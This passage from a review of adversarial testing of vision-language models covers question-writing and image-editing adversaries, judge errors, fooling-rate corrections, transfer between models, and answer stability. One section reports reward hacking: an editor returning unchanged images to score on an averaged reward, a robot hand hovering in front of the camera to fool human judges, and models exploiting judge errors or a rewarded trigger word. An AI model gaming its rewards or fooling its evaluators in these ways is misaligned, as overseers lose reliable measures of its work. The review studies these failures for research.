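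Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, but the 80% figure for validity is little evidence that Gemini can identify invalid questions. Gemini accepts about 83% of the questions from reinforcement learning. If people accept a similar share, an evaluator that approved every question would agree with them about 83% of the time. The figure for failures is better evidence, because the target's replies are split almost evenly between right and wrong, so random guessing would match people's judgments only about half the time.

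A 25% error rate would also distort the fooling rates. Suppose that human judgements are always right and that Gemini misjudges a quarter of correct replies and a quarter of incorrect ones. A true fooling rate p would then be measured as 0.25 + 0.5p. The measured 47.6% for reinforcement learning would correspond to a true rate of about 45%, and the 32.2% for zero-shot questions to only about 14%. Such errors pull every rate towards 50% and so shrink the measured differences between methods.

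Other errors could exaggerate the difference. If Gemini and the verifier tend to misjudge the same kinds of question, training will have produced more of those questions, and Gemini will count them as failures of the target. Jain and colleagues report that reinforcement learning also came out ahead in the human judgements, which supports the ranking of the methods more than the exact percentages.

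The verifier has no answer key, so it must be able to answer each question itself. It will usually miss errors that it would also make. A model with 30 billion weights can plausibly judge targets with three to eight billion, but using it as the verifier becomes harder to justify as the target improves. Jain and colleagues leave larger proprietary models to future work.

### Question styles and preference pairs

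In *FuzzingRL*, Xu and colleagues give the adversary more guidance about what to ask. They divide visual understanding into 24 skills and have the adversary write one question per skill for each photograph. They also provide eight styles for varying a question. The idea comes from fuzzing in software testing, where engineers feed a program many altered inputs to see which make it fail. One example turns a plain question about the number of cars into one about how many there would be if 20 more arrived.

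The adversary is Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the target is Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each round, the adversary writes questions, the target answers them, and GPT-4o and human annotators together assign the scores of 1, 0 and −1 described in the background section. Xu and colleagues turn the results into pairs of a better and a worse question, and train on them with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better output in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the model. It needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model.

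A pair records only which question scored higher. Scoring an unanswerable question −5 instead of −1 would therefore produce the same pairs as long as the order stayed the same, even though the size of the penalty had a large effect in the earlier examples. Making the adversary more cautious would require more pairs in which the worse question is unanswerable.

Over four rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the adversary's questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%, so its error rate rose by a factor of about 2.6. The adversary had already learned the required formats before the first round, so the rise doesn't come from learning to write well-formed questions. Human annotators found 7.75% of the final adversary's questions unanswerable.

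When Xu and colleagues showed the styles as examples to untrained models, the models wrote questions that fooled GPT-4o more often. The fooling rate rose from 6.71% to 14.67% for questions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 7.59% to 9.62% for questions that GPT-4o wrote itself. The share of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions that were unanswerable fell from 9.33% to 2.33%.

### Two fooling rates for GPT-4o

In its main comparison, *FuzzingRL* reports that the trained adversary had a fooling rate of 34.47% against GPT-4o. But 34.47 is exactly 100 minus 65.53, the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Another table lists GPT-4o's accuracy on the trained adversary's questions as 83.86%, which makes the fooling rate 16.14%.

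Most likely, 34.47% is the result for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the main comparison has the wrong model name. Two different models are very unlikely to have the same error rate to the hundredth of a percent. Even if the two tables use different photographs, that would hardly explain a gap of 18 percentage points.

This matters because the same comparison includes untrained question writers, whose questions presumably did go to GPT-4o. If so, the trained adversary's success rate in that comparison comes from an easier target than the others'. Its success rate against GPT-4o is 16.14%, which is still about twice that of GPT-4o's own questions but barely above the 14.67% of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the eight styles. Training would then have brought a model with seven billion weights level with one ten times larger, which is useful but much less striking than the original comparison.

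Xu and colleagues also describe the improvement as a rise from 0%. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote only unanswerable questions in this comparison, which left no valid questions for calculating a fooling rate. The rise from 13.42% to 34.47% is a better measure of what the four rounds achieved, because it doesn't depend on which model answered in the main comparison, but it applies only to the target the adversary trained against. For GPT-4o, 16.14% is the safer figure.

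### Other ways to judge a question

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the verifier with agreement among several VLMs. Its adversary, a version of Gemma3-4B trained with GRPO, can write both questions and instructions for changing the picture. The adversary receives a reward of 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the one the other models agree on, and 0 if it doesn't. The method still needs a judge, but the judge only has to compare two pieces of text.

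The method assumes that a question is probably answerable if the other models agree on an answer, and that the target is rarely right when all the others are wrong. The second assumption may hold for ordinary questions, but an adversary gets the full reward for finding an exception and could learn to look for more. The method also misses any error that all the models share, because there is no disagreement to reward.

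To test the adversary, Liu, Mao and colleagues had it produce 20,000 new pairs of pictures and questions for PaliGemma2-3B, a small VLM from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the reference answers, and people checked the cases where those two disagreed. PaliGemma2-3B was wrong on 91.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% when the researchers only prompted the same system to produce difficult pairs. This suggests that the adversary mostly found real errors rather than exceptions to the second assumption.

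The 91.1% is a share of everything the adversary produced, so the closest figure from Jain and colleagues is 39.7%, not 47.6%. The gap doesn't show that one adversary is better, because the targets differ, this adversary could also change the pictures, and its reward has no term for diversity. The researchers found errors in many categories, but without such a term, some kinds of question may account for a large share of the successes.

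A judge may also share its weights with the model that answers. In *RISE* (2026), a method for training VLMs on questions they generate themselves, the current answering model also judges whether each question is valid, and the question writer's reward includes this judgment. Sharing weights removes the need for a separate judge model, but if the model misreads a picture, the same error may lead it to accept a bad question about that picture.

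*Questioning the Questions* (2026) trains a model to reject faulty text-only mathematics questions before the question writer is introduced. The model receives a reward of 1 for answering a valid question correctly or for replying "INVALID" to a faulty one. It receives a penalty of λ for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting every difficult question. The researchers added this training because invalid questions appeared to contribute to a collapse in performance when a question writer and a solver trained together.

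### What questions and image edits can each show

An image edit allows a comparison of the target's answers before and after the change. If the target locates a phone correctly until an edit adds a canister beside it, the canister probably caused the error, provided that the edit changed nothing else. A newly written question has no such comparison, so a wrong answer could come from misreading the image, faulty reasoning, unfamiliar wording or a lack of general knowledge. Image edits are therefore better for measuring whether a correct answer is stable, while new questions are better for finding tasks that the target can't do.

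A question can also be simply hard, and if people fail it as often as the target does, the target's failure shows limited ability rather than brittleness. Xu and colleagues list human accuracy on their adversary's questions as 100%, which suggests that people find them easy. But people also decided which answers were correct, so the figure may be high partly for that reason. A separate group answering without seeing the reference answers would provide a firmer comparison.

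An adversary can test whether a model's answers are stable by rewording a question without changing its meaning. Xu and colleagues give the example of asking which object is closer to "you" and then which is closer to "the camera", a change that can reverse the model's answer. Rewording restores the before-and-after comparison that an image edit provides, and it needs a less demanding check because the judge only has to confirm that the two questions mean the same thing.

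An advantage of written questions is that every picture is a real photograph. When Liu, Mao and colleagues compared the 3-billion-parameter and 28-billion-parameter versions of PaliGemma2, they used only questions about the original photographs, so that the style of generated images couldn't affect the result. The larger model did worse in some categories, including counting and colour recognition. They then edited the images to look for details that affect an answer, and found small changes to irrelevant objects that made the larger model fail while the smaller one stayed correct.

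The same study roughly compares how useful the two kinds of adversary are by how much a model improves after training on their output. On GQA, a test of general visual questions, written questions raised PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy from 66.2% to 68.5%, and image edits raised it to 67.2%. On AI2D, which asks about diagrams, written questions raised accuracy from 74.7% to 78.2%, and image edits raised it to 76.3%. But on RefCOCO, where the model must mark an object's exact location, only image edits helped. The researchers could keep the object in place during an edit and reuse its recorded position, whereas a new question about a different object had no reliable position to check against.

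## What adversaries do when the reward leaves a gap

Reward hacking is earning a reward in a way that the designer did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The program steering the boat got points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered in circles there, while the boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

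Reward hacking can arise because the reward measures the wrong thing or because the environment contains a loophole, though Dharna and colleagues note that the two overlap. An adversary is supposed to find surprising ways to make the target fail, so an unexpected trick is a hack only when the adversary earns reward without exposing a real error, or by exposing the same error repeatedly.

The clearest evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system and compare the results.

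### Stretched scenes

In the CLEVR game, one check limits where the objects can go and another recomputes the right answer. Mouselinos and colleagues found that without the first check, the adversary spread the objects far apart, which had the same effect as moving the camera back until they were barely visible. In their examples, the target models mistook a blue cube for a sphere and described a large brown cylinder and a large yellow cube as small.

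The second check can't catch this because the program reads "large" from the scene graph, where the label stays the same however far away the camera is. CLEVR draws small objects at about 40% of the size of large ones, so a person could still judge the cylinder's size by comparing it with its neighbours. If all the objects were large, there would be little to compare it with, and the picture would no longer give good evidence for the recorded answer, even though that answer would still be correct.

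Removing the second check would do more damage. When an edit changes the right answer, a target that answers correctly before and after the edit also changes its answer, so the adversary would get the full reward. The most accurate target would then look the most fragile. Mouselinos and colleagues write that without this check every manipulation would be "falsely" successful. That applies only to edits that change the right answer, but an adversary would soon learn to make mostly those edits. Their paper gives no success rates for the game without either check, so the size of the effect is unknown.

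### Extra bicycles and unchanged pictures

Before doing any training of their own, Bao and colleagues asked Qwen-Image-Edit to add a distractor to a photograph. The question about the photograph was where a bicycle was in relation to a boat, and the editor added a bicycle. The researchers attributed this to a misunderstood instruction. It was not reward hacking, because they had not yet introduced a reward.

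Bao and colleagues' reward could easily have encouraged the editor to keep adding bicycles, because the SSIM check does not detect a second bicycle outside the protected boxes. The supervised training described earlier gave the editor a different habit before reinforcement learning began. They report no run without that training, so it is unknown how often the editor would otherwise have kept adding bicycles.

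Bao and colleagues tested the SSIM check by removing it as a filter on the edited pictures they used to train the target, but they did not test removing it from the adversary's reward. Without the filter, the target's accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, fell from 72.00% to 70.75%. Its accuracy on VStar stayed at 77.31%, which they explain by noting that the adversary's reward already discouraged severe damage to the important objects.

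If that is right, the ablation measures what a second check adds to the first. It doesn't show what the adversary would do without any SSIM check. The loss of 1.25 points is also small, and the researchers report one score per variant with no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the difference is chance.

A clearer case of an image editor exploiting its reward comes from work with a different aim. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an editor to follow instructions. One score, E, measured how well it carried out the edit, and another, C, how well it preserved everything else. Both ran from 0 to 1. The first reward was a simple average:

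R = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × E

The editor learned to return pictures almost identical to the originals. An unchanged copy has C = 1 and E = 0, so it earns 0.5. An honest but clumsy edit with C = 0.5 and E = 0.4 earns only 0.45. Giving E a weight of 0.6 helped slightly, but the editor still took the shortcut. The researchers then multiplied the terms:

R = E × (0.6 + 0.4 × C)

The copy now earns nothing and the clumsy edit earns 0.32. According to Zhao and colleagues, this stopped the reward hacking. The plain formula in the background section multiplies V by F for the same reason, so that a high score on one requirement can't make up for complete failure on the other.

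Other gaps appear when the reward has no term for realism. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded an image generator only for following instructions, it produced black shadows of the requested objects for short prompts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that images with unrealistic artefacts scored highly under every type of reward it examined. AOT's reward doesn't measure realism either, so an adversary trained on it could succeed with unrealistic images.

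### Repeated questions

Jain and colleagues, whose adversary writes questions, ran the most complete set of ablations. Their full reward includes the penalty for invalid questions and two diversity terms, one for a question's meaning and one for its opening words. Lexical diversity in the table measures how evenly the questions are spread over different two-word openings.

| Reward for valid failures, plus | Valid questions | Fooling rate | Lexical diversity | Skills tested |
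|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 89.67% | 66.70% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Penalty and meaning term | 87.18% | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Penalty and both diversity terms | 83.44% | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Both diversity terms, no penalty | 75.82% | 47.47% | 0.56 | 123 |

The adversary trained without diversity terms in its reward has the highest fooling rate and the highest share of valid questions. About 60% of its outputs are valid questions that fool the target, compared with 40% under the full reward. But it achieves this by repeating templates such as "How many...". The failures may all be real, and they might be enough for someone who only wants to study counting. For a survey of the target's weaknesses, each additional counting error adds very little once many have been found.

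The meaning term hardly affected the openings, probably because it compares questions only within one photograph. "How many cups are there?" and "How many dogs are there?" do not count as repeats if they are about different photographs.

An adversary can also exploit the reward term for opening words, which gives a bonus of 1/(1 + n) when n stored questions share the opening. When Jain and colleagues defined the opening as the first word alone, the adversary switched between words such as "What" and "How" without changing the questions much. For example, "How many cups are there?" could become "What number of cups are there?" The fooling rate was 63.98%, and lexical diversity was 0.16, as low as with no diversity terms.

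The formula helps explain why. English questions begin with only a few words, so all the counts soon become large. Once 99 stored questions begin with "How" and 99 with "What", either word earns a bonus of 0.01, so the bonus doesn't favor either one. There are far more two-word openings, so some always remain rare.

Longer openings did not help further. With four words, lexical diversity fell to 0.32 and the number of skills fell to 108. Jain and colleagues suggest that such a specific rule makes the reward too sparse. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that longer openings have lower counts and therefore earn larger bonuses. "How many red cups..." and "How many blue cups..." count as different four-word openings, so changing a colour is enough to earn a high bonus.

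The two-word rule looks best partly because the researchers measured lexical diversity over the first two words, which is what that rule rewards. A three-word rule scored lower on lexical diversity, at 0.45, but higher on diversity of meaning, at 82.71 against 64.96 for the two-word rule. The measure became less reliable once it was a target, an example of Goodhart's law, which Dharna and colleagues also cite. The two-word rule also had a higher skill count, at 126 against 109 for three words, but these counts depend on how language models group the questions.

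### False failures from an imperfect judge

These comparisons assume that the judge labels answers correctly, but even a fairly accurate judge can put many correct answers on a list of failures. Suppose an adversary writes 1,000 valid questions and the target answers 20% of them wrongly. Suppose also that the judge mislabels 10% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. It then flags 180 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the 800 correct ones, so 80 of the 260 flagged answers, or 31%, are not failures.

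The problem gets worse as the target improves, because there are more correct answers to misjudge and fewer real errors to find. The table uses the same judge throughout.

| Questions truly answered wrongly | Flagged, out of 1,000 | Not real failures | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| 5% | 140 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 108 | 99 | 92% |

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can correct the total. Let m be the measured fooling rate, a the share of correct answers that the judge flags, and b the share of wrong answers that it misses. The formula that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend then becomes

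true rate = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20, the correct figure. But it does not identify the 80 false entries, so they remain on the list.

### How training finds the judge's errors

An adversary receives the same reward whether the target or the judge made the mistake. If the judge's errors are random, this mostly slows learning. In the example, a real failure is rewarded 90% of the time and a correct answer 10% of the time, so real failures still earn more on average, but by 0.8 instead of 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that training often tolerates considerable random error, although some models and set-ups tolerate much less.

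Errors that depend on the question are more dangerous. Suppose that the target answers 20% of questions about cups wrongly and the judge errs 10% of the time in each direction, as before. The target answers only 2% of questions about reflections wrongly, but the judge finds reflections confusing and flags 40% of the correct answers. It catches 90% of the wrong ones. Its measured fooling rates are:

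- cups: 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 26%
- reflections: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.4 = 41%

As training shifts the adversary from cups to reflections, its measured fooling rate rises from 26% to 41% while its true fooling rate falls from 20% to 2%.

In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a language model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the trigger word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. By that reasoning, an image editor that often adds a second bicycle before training is a worse starting point than one that rarely does.

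These models were learning to solve problems, not to attack another model, which affects which errors matter. A judge that is too lenient about questions can reward the adversary for unfair ones, and leniency about the target's replies hides real failures. Gupta and Joshi find that judge models tend to be lenient, with some exceptions. If that also holds for questions about images, an adversary is more likely to exploit the check on the question than the check on the reply.

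### Programs, other judges and people

If a program computes the answer from a scene graph, the adversary has no judge to mislead. But this method can't be used on photographs, and the program checks only the conditions its author wrote into it. The stretched CLEVR scenes, for example, had correct recorded answers, so checking the answers alone would not have flagged them.

A second judge, like the one Jain and colleagues used for their measurements, can show whether the adversary has learned to exploit the first judge's errors. Errors that only the first judge makes should then lower the measured fooling rate instead of raising it. A second judge helps less the more often both make the same mistake. In the 1,000-question example, requiring two judges with independent errors to agree would leave 162 real failures and only eight false ones. If the judges always made the same mistakes, all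 80 false entries would remain. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes. Adding the second judge to the reward would also let the adversary adapt to it.

People can check a sample of the results. In a small test by Mouselinos and colleagues, half of the 20 examples were edits that had fooled a model without changing the correct answer, and participants recognised that the answer was unchanged in 91% of these cases. The program had already established the answers, so the test mainly showed that people could still see them in the pictures.

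Human checks cost money, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If people check 100 flagged failures and reject 31, the true share of false entries could plausibly be from 22% to 40%. The correction formula also requires labelled examples to estimate the judge's error rates. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 examples are needed to narrow the range for the corrected score to ten percentage points.

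Those examples should come from the trained adversary, because training can change the kinds of question the judge receives. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises against using one set of error rates by default for all the models being compared. In the example of cups and reflections, correcting the measured 41% with error rates estimated on cups would give an estimate of about 39%, when the true rate is 2%.

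An adversary can mislead people too. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to appear to grasp the object by hovering between it and the camera. The researchers solved this by adding visual depth cues. For edited photographs, comparing the two versions directly may help. Zhao and colleagues found that AI judges rated edits more accurately after a model had listed the differences between the pictures, which should include changes such as a second bicycle.

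Human checks let researchers compare adversaries by the number of confirmed failures instead of the fooling rate. Per 1,000 valid questions, the adversary that asks about reflections has 410 flagged failures, of which 18 are real. The one that asks about cups has 260, of which 180 are real, so it is the better test despite its lower fooling rate. To detect an adversary that repeats "How many...", researchers also need to count how many different weaknesses its questions reveal, because its failures can all be genuine.

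## What the failures have in common and how far they transfer

Any wrong answer to a fair question is a failure, but what a developer can do about it depends on the cause. A model that mistakes a cube for a sphere may need a better image encoder, while one that recognises every object but miscounts them has a different problem. Researchers have looked for causes inside the target models and checked which kinds of question repeatedly cause errors and whether other models make the same mistakes.

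### Perception and reasoning in the CLEVR game

Mouselinos and colleagues define a changed answer in their game as a failure of reasoning, and in their appendices they look for evidence that errors in vision did not cause it. They argue that an object detector still recognises the objects in the edited scenes, that people can still answer the questions, and that at least one target model, MDETR, identifies every object correctly but still answers wrongly.

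The detector combines Slot Attention, a network that separates a picture into objects, with a classifier that names each object's attributes. The researchers ran it on scenes before and after the edits and found no pair in which the number of objects or their attributes differed. They show two pairs, with four objects in each, and do not say how many they checked.

This makes it unlikely that the edits hid or disguised the objects, but it is weak evidence about the targets. The detector is a separate model, so a target could still misrecognise an object that the detector gets right. The printed results also omit the objects' positions, which the adversary changes, and list only colour, size, material and shape, which it cannot change. When FiLM was asked for the colour of the block left of a big blue ball and changed its answer from purple to brown, it may have recognised both blocks correctly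 but misjudged which one was on the left. This test could not detect such a visual error.

In the small human test mentioned earlier, people judged whether the answer was the same for both scenes in each of 20 pairs. They recognised 91% of the unchanged answers and 95% of the changed ones. The appendix doesn't give the number of participants. It describes half of the pairs both as edits that failed to fool a model and as edits that changed the correct answer, but only the second description fits the 95%. People were scored only on whether they correctly chose "same" or "different", so someone who misread both pictures in the same way could still have been marked right. The test supports the claim that the scenes are fair, but it doesn't show where in a model the error occurs.

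The researchers also compared the internal workings of four of the targets on an original scene and on an edited scene that fooled the model. SAN's attention maps showed the steps from one object to the next in the original scenes, but settled on a single object in the edited ones. FiLM responded to several irrelevant objects in one example, and in another it seemed to include a purple cube among the spheres. Mouselinos and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether these errors are visual.

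The evidence for faulty reasoning is strongest in TbD. TbD generates its list of steps without using the image, so the list was the same for both scenes. The attention maps also matched until the last step. In one example, the last map peaked near a big yellow ball, which the question had excluded by asking about "other" objects. MDETR classified every object correctly and the researchers found no pattern, so by elimination they attribute its errors to reasoning. However, MDETR could still have misjudged the objects' positions.

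The appendix shows only a few examples for each model, and an attention map shows where a network gives weight, not what caused its answer. To test the cause in TbD, a researcher could replace the faulty last map with a correct one and see whether the model gives the right answer again.

The target that receives the scene graph provides stronger evidence. It also loses accuracy, and poor vision cannot be the reason, so some failures in the game are failures of reasoning. But this target is a different network from FiLM and MDETR, so its result does not show what share of their errors has the same cause.

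### Testing what the target itself recognises

A more direct method is to question the target model about each step. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, using four VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters and almost 7,000 questions about famous people, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They first replaced each picture with a white canvas and discarded any question that one of the models could still answer.

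They then asked the target whether the picture showed the named subject, and repeated the question with three wrong names. The target passed only if it said yes to the right name and no to the other three. A model that guessed would pass about 6% of the time. If the target passed but answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included. A right answer meant the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the picture, and another wrong answer suggested it lacked the fact. In one example, a model recognised a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, but placed it on the east coast of North America.

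Vo and colleagues warn that these labels describe test results and do not prove a cause, but the same approach would still improve on the outside detector in the CLEVR game. After the edit that fooled FiLM, the researchers could ask FiLM whether there is a purple block left of the big blue ball and whether there is a brown one there. If it answered both correctly but still named the wrong colour, the error would have to arise after it had located the blocks.

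Part of the disagreement would remain, because researchers separate perception from reasoning differently. Mouselinos and colleagues attribute counting errors to the number of reasoning steps. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) classes counting difficulties as perceptual, and a prompt for an error-checking model in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) lists both wrong counts and wrong spatial relations as perception errors. By that standard, many of the failures in the CLEVR game would be perceptual. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that most mistakes by Vision-R1, a VLM trained to reason, were perception errors, but such a figure depends on whether counting errors are classed as perception errors.

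### Questions that cause errors again and again

In the CLEVR game, the adversary had most success with questions about how many objects there are and whether an object exists, but the reason is less clear. Guessing can't explain the result for existence questions. If the edits reduced the model to guessing, it would still be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only one time in eight on a question about colour, so existence questions should look more robust than colour questions.

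Counting is also a notable weakness in photographs. Xu and colleagues found that VLMs count small numbers of objects reliably, but their accuracy drops sharply above five. The adversary trained by Jain and colleagues also concentrated on counting when its reward had no diversity terms. With the full reward, it asked many questions about quantities early in training and fewer later, but asked about spatial relations throughout. Jain and colleagues suggest that it moved on after exhausting the easier weaknesses, though the diversity bonus may also have pushed it away from counting.

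Xu and colleagues describe two other patterns without giving rates for them. An added condition, such as the 20 extra cars in their earlier example, often leads to a wrong count, and models tend to say "yes" too often. That tendency may not be general. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* includes accuracies from NaturalBench, a dataset in which every question is paired with two pictures that have different answers. With unaltered pictures, accuracy was 81% where the answer was "no" and 73% where it was "yes", which is the opposite of a bias towards "yes". An adversary rewarded for errors will concentrate on whichever wording misleads the model it is attacking.

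Jain and colleagues compared failures by skill across three targets. The table gives the percentage of valid questions that each target answered wrongly when the adversary was Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Skill | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All skills | 47.6 | 44.6 | 29.4 |
| Sign recognition | 57.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |
| Logo recognition | 56.6 | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| Label detection | 61.9 | 49.4 | 43.1 |
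| Fine-grained difference detection | 58.2 | 44.4 | 12.2 |
| Adjacency relations | 51.4 | 46.3 | 16.4 |
| Part comparison | 55.7 | 30.4 | 22.2 |

Signs, logos and labels remain difficult for all three models, while the failure rate for detecting fine differences falls from 58.2% in the smallest model to 12.2% in the largest. Jain and colleagues conclude that larger models overcome some weaknesses and not others. But the largest model also belongs to a newer generation, and its newer training or design probably accounts for much of the improvement. The failure rate falls by 14 points between the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, which share a generation, and by 32 points between the 7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, which are almost the same size.

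The adversary also trained separately against each target, so the three columns come from different questions. A low failure rate can mean that the target has improved or that this adversary never learned to test the skill well. On recognising parts of a user interface, the 8-billion-parameter model failed 23.5% of the questions from the smaller adversary but 50.0% of those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It failed about half or more of the questions on signs and logos from either adversary, which is stronger evidence of a lasting weakness. However, some signs in everyday photographs are too small or blurred for anyone to read, and a judge that accepts questions about them would inflate these rates.

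### Transfer from one model to another

If several models share a weakness, questions that an adversary learned to ask one of them should also fool the others. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving their adversary's questions to three VLMs not used in its training. In the early rounds, the questions fooled both the target and the other models increasingly often. From about the fourth round, the fooling rate on the other models levelled off and in some cases fell, while the rate on the target kept rising, so the researchers stopped after four rounds.

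A simple mixture of questions can produce this pattern. Suppose that questions exploiting shared weaknesses fool every model 30% of the time, and that questions specialised to the target fool it 40% of the time but other models only 10%. If 60% of the adversary's questions exploit shared weaknesses, the adversary fools the target 34% of the time and the others 22%. If training lowers that share to 30%, the rate rises to 37% on the target and falls to 16% on the others. The reward depends only on the target, so it does not penalise this shift.

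The final adversary's questions produced an error rate of 34.5% in the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The rates for other models were 32.6% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, 30.4% for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, 26.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 21.3% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 16.1% for GPT-4o. The target did worse than LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a model with a quarter as many weights, which suggests that some of the questions exploit weaknesses specific to the target.

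These rates do not show how much of the difficulty comes from training the question generator. Xu and colleagues write that the other models did worse on its questions than on questions from two untrained generators, but they list results only for the trained one. A reader therefore can't tell whether training raised LLaVA's error rate from 10% or from 30%.

The comparison between the trained adversary and untrained question writers was probably run on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, not GPT-4o. The error rates of 6.71% and 14.67% on questions from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B seemed to be a baseline for GPT-4o, but Xu and colleagues elsewhere report the same results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, as accuracies of 93.29% and 85.33%. This change of model overturns the earlier assessment that training brought little benefit, because the trained adversary did more than twice as well against its own target as the best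 untrained writer. There is no baseline for GPT-4o, so the benefit of training there is unknown.

High transfer can also come from questions that are hard or unfair for every model. If an adversary learned to ask about unreadable signs, for example, its questions would transfer very well. If transfer drops while the target's error rate rises, that points to real differences between models, since unfair questions alone should fool the other models too.

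Studies without an adversary also provide evidence of shared weaknesses. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* found that much larger closed models are more likely to answer a question correctly when small open models give stable answers to it under harmless changes. A tester can therefore use a small model's stability to help choose questions for a model that is expensive to query.

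### How often answers change without an adversary

An adversary's success rate includes answers that would have changed under almost any edit. Researchers can estimate how many by making small random edits. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (September 2026) did this in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* by slightly brightening or darkening the pictures in multi-step physics problems. Each picture received 15 random shifts of about half a photographic stop, which multiplies or divides the light by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The reported rate is the share of pictures for which at least one shift changed the answer.

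The rate was 9.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. These rates depend on the number of attempts, which was 15. If every picture were equally likely to cause a change, a single shift would change about 0.7% of GPT-5.5's answers and 1.6% of Claude's. Some pictures are less stable than others, so the averages for a single shift are probably higher, but they can't exceed the rates for all 15 attempts.

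*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench with 27 changes to each picture, such as shifting it a few pixels or rotating it by 30 degrees. On average, a single change altered 7% of answers, but 36% of pictures had at least one altered answer. If the altered answers had been spread evenly, about 86% of pictures would have had at least one. The instability is therefore concentrated in a minority of pictures, which an adversary can learn to exploit. For GPT-4o, a single sideways shift of up to 16 pixels altered 8% of answers, and 19% of pictures had an answer altered by at least one such shift.

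A fooling rate therefore needs a baseline with the same number of attempts. Suppose an adversary fools the target on 30% of pictures with one edit each, and a random harmless edit changes 10% of the answers. If the two effects are independent, the adversary's contribution is (0.30 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 22%. If the adversary needed up to 15 attempts per picture to reach the same 30%, and 15 random attempts gave a baseline of 28%, its contribution would be less than 3%. The baseline should also use similar edits and the same starting pictures.

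Mouselinos and colleagues compared the adversary with random rearrangement on CLEVR, using games of ten in which the adversary had already found failures. They gave a random scene generator up to 5,000 attempts per question and applied the same validity checks. Random rearrangement lowered FiLM's accuracy from 96.2% to 95.8%, while the adversary lowered it to 84.0%. Random scenes did not lower MDETR's accuracy at all. On these figures, almost none of the adversary's success comes from general instability.

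The gap is surprisingly large. An adversary starts with a nearly random policy and has to find its first failures by chance, so 5,000 random attempts should find some too, unless training used far more attempts per question. The appendix does not explain the gap.

The study of exposure shifts also provides the most recent evidence about strong models. It tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which both date from 2026 but have since been overtaken by newer models. The strongest closed model in Xu and colleagues' transfer test was GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 answered 93.2% of the original questions correctly and Claude 91.8%, yet Claude's answers changed more than twice as often, so high accuracy evidently does not guarantee stable answers. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because companies do not always let users switch off random sampling. Asking about the unchanged picture 15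 times would show how much the answers vary without any edit.

The models also tended to change their answers on the same pictures. GPT-5.5 changed its answer on 41 pictures, and 31 of these also affected Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with about 20 expected if the two models' changes were unrelated. For Claude, the odds of a change were 5.2 times as high on pictures that affected Qwen3-VL-8B as on the others. Jung and colleagues did not train an adversary, but the overlap suggests that an adversary trained on a small open model could find some of the weak points of a much stronger model.

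### From edited pictures to the physical world

An edited picture is useful as a warning only if the same change in a real scene would cause a similar failure. The best test of this comes from robotics. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used edited pictures to predict how often a robot arm would grasp objects successfully, then ran more than 500 trials on the actual robot.

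The researchers tested two control policies, which turn camera images into movements. Each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. The researchers chose twelve changes to the scene in advance, including coloured lighting, a different table colour, a person standing nearby and a change in the table's height. For each change, an image editor produced 100 pictures, and a VLM checked that the pictures matched the instruction.

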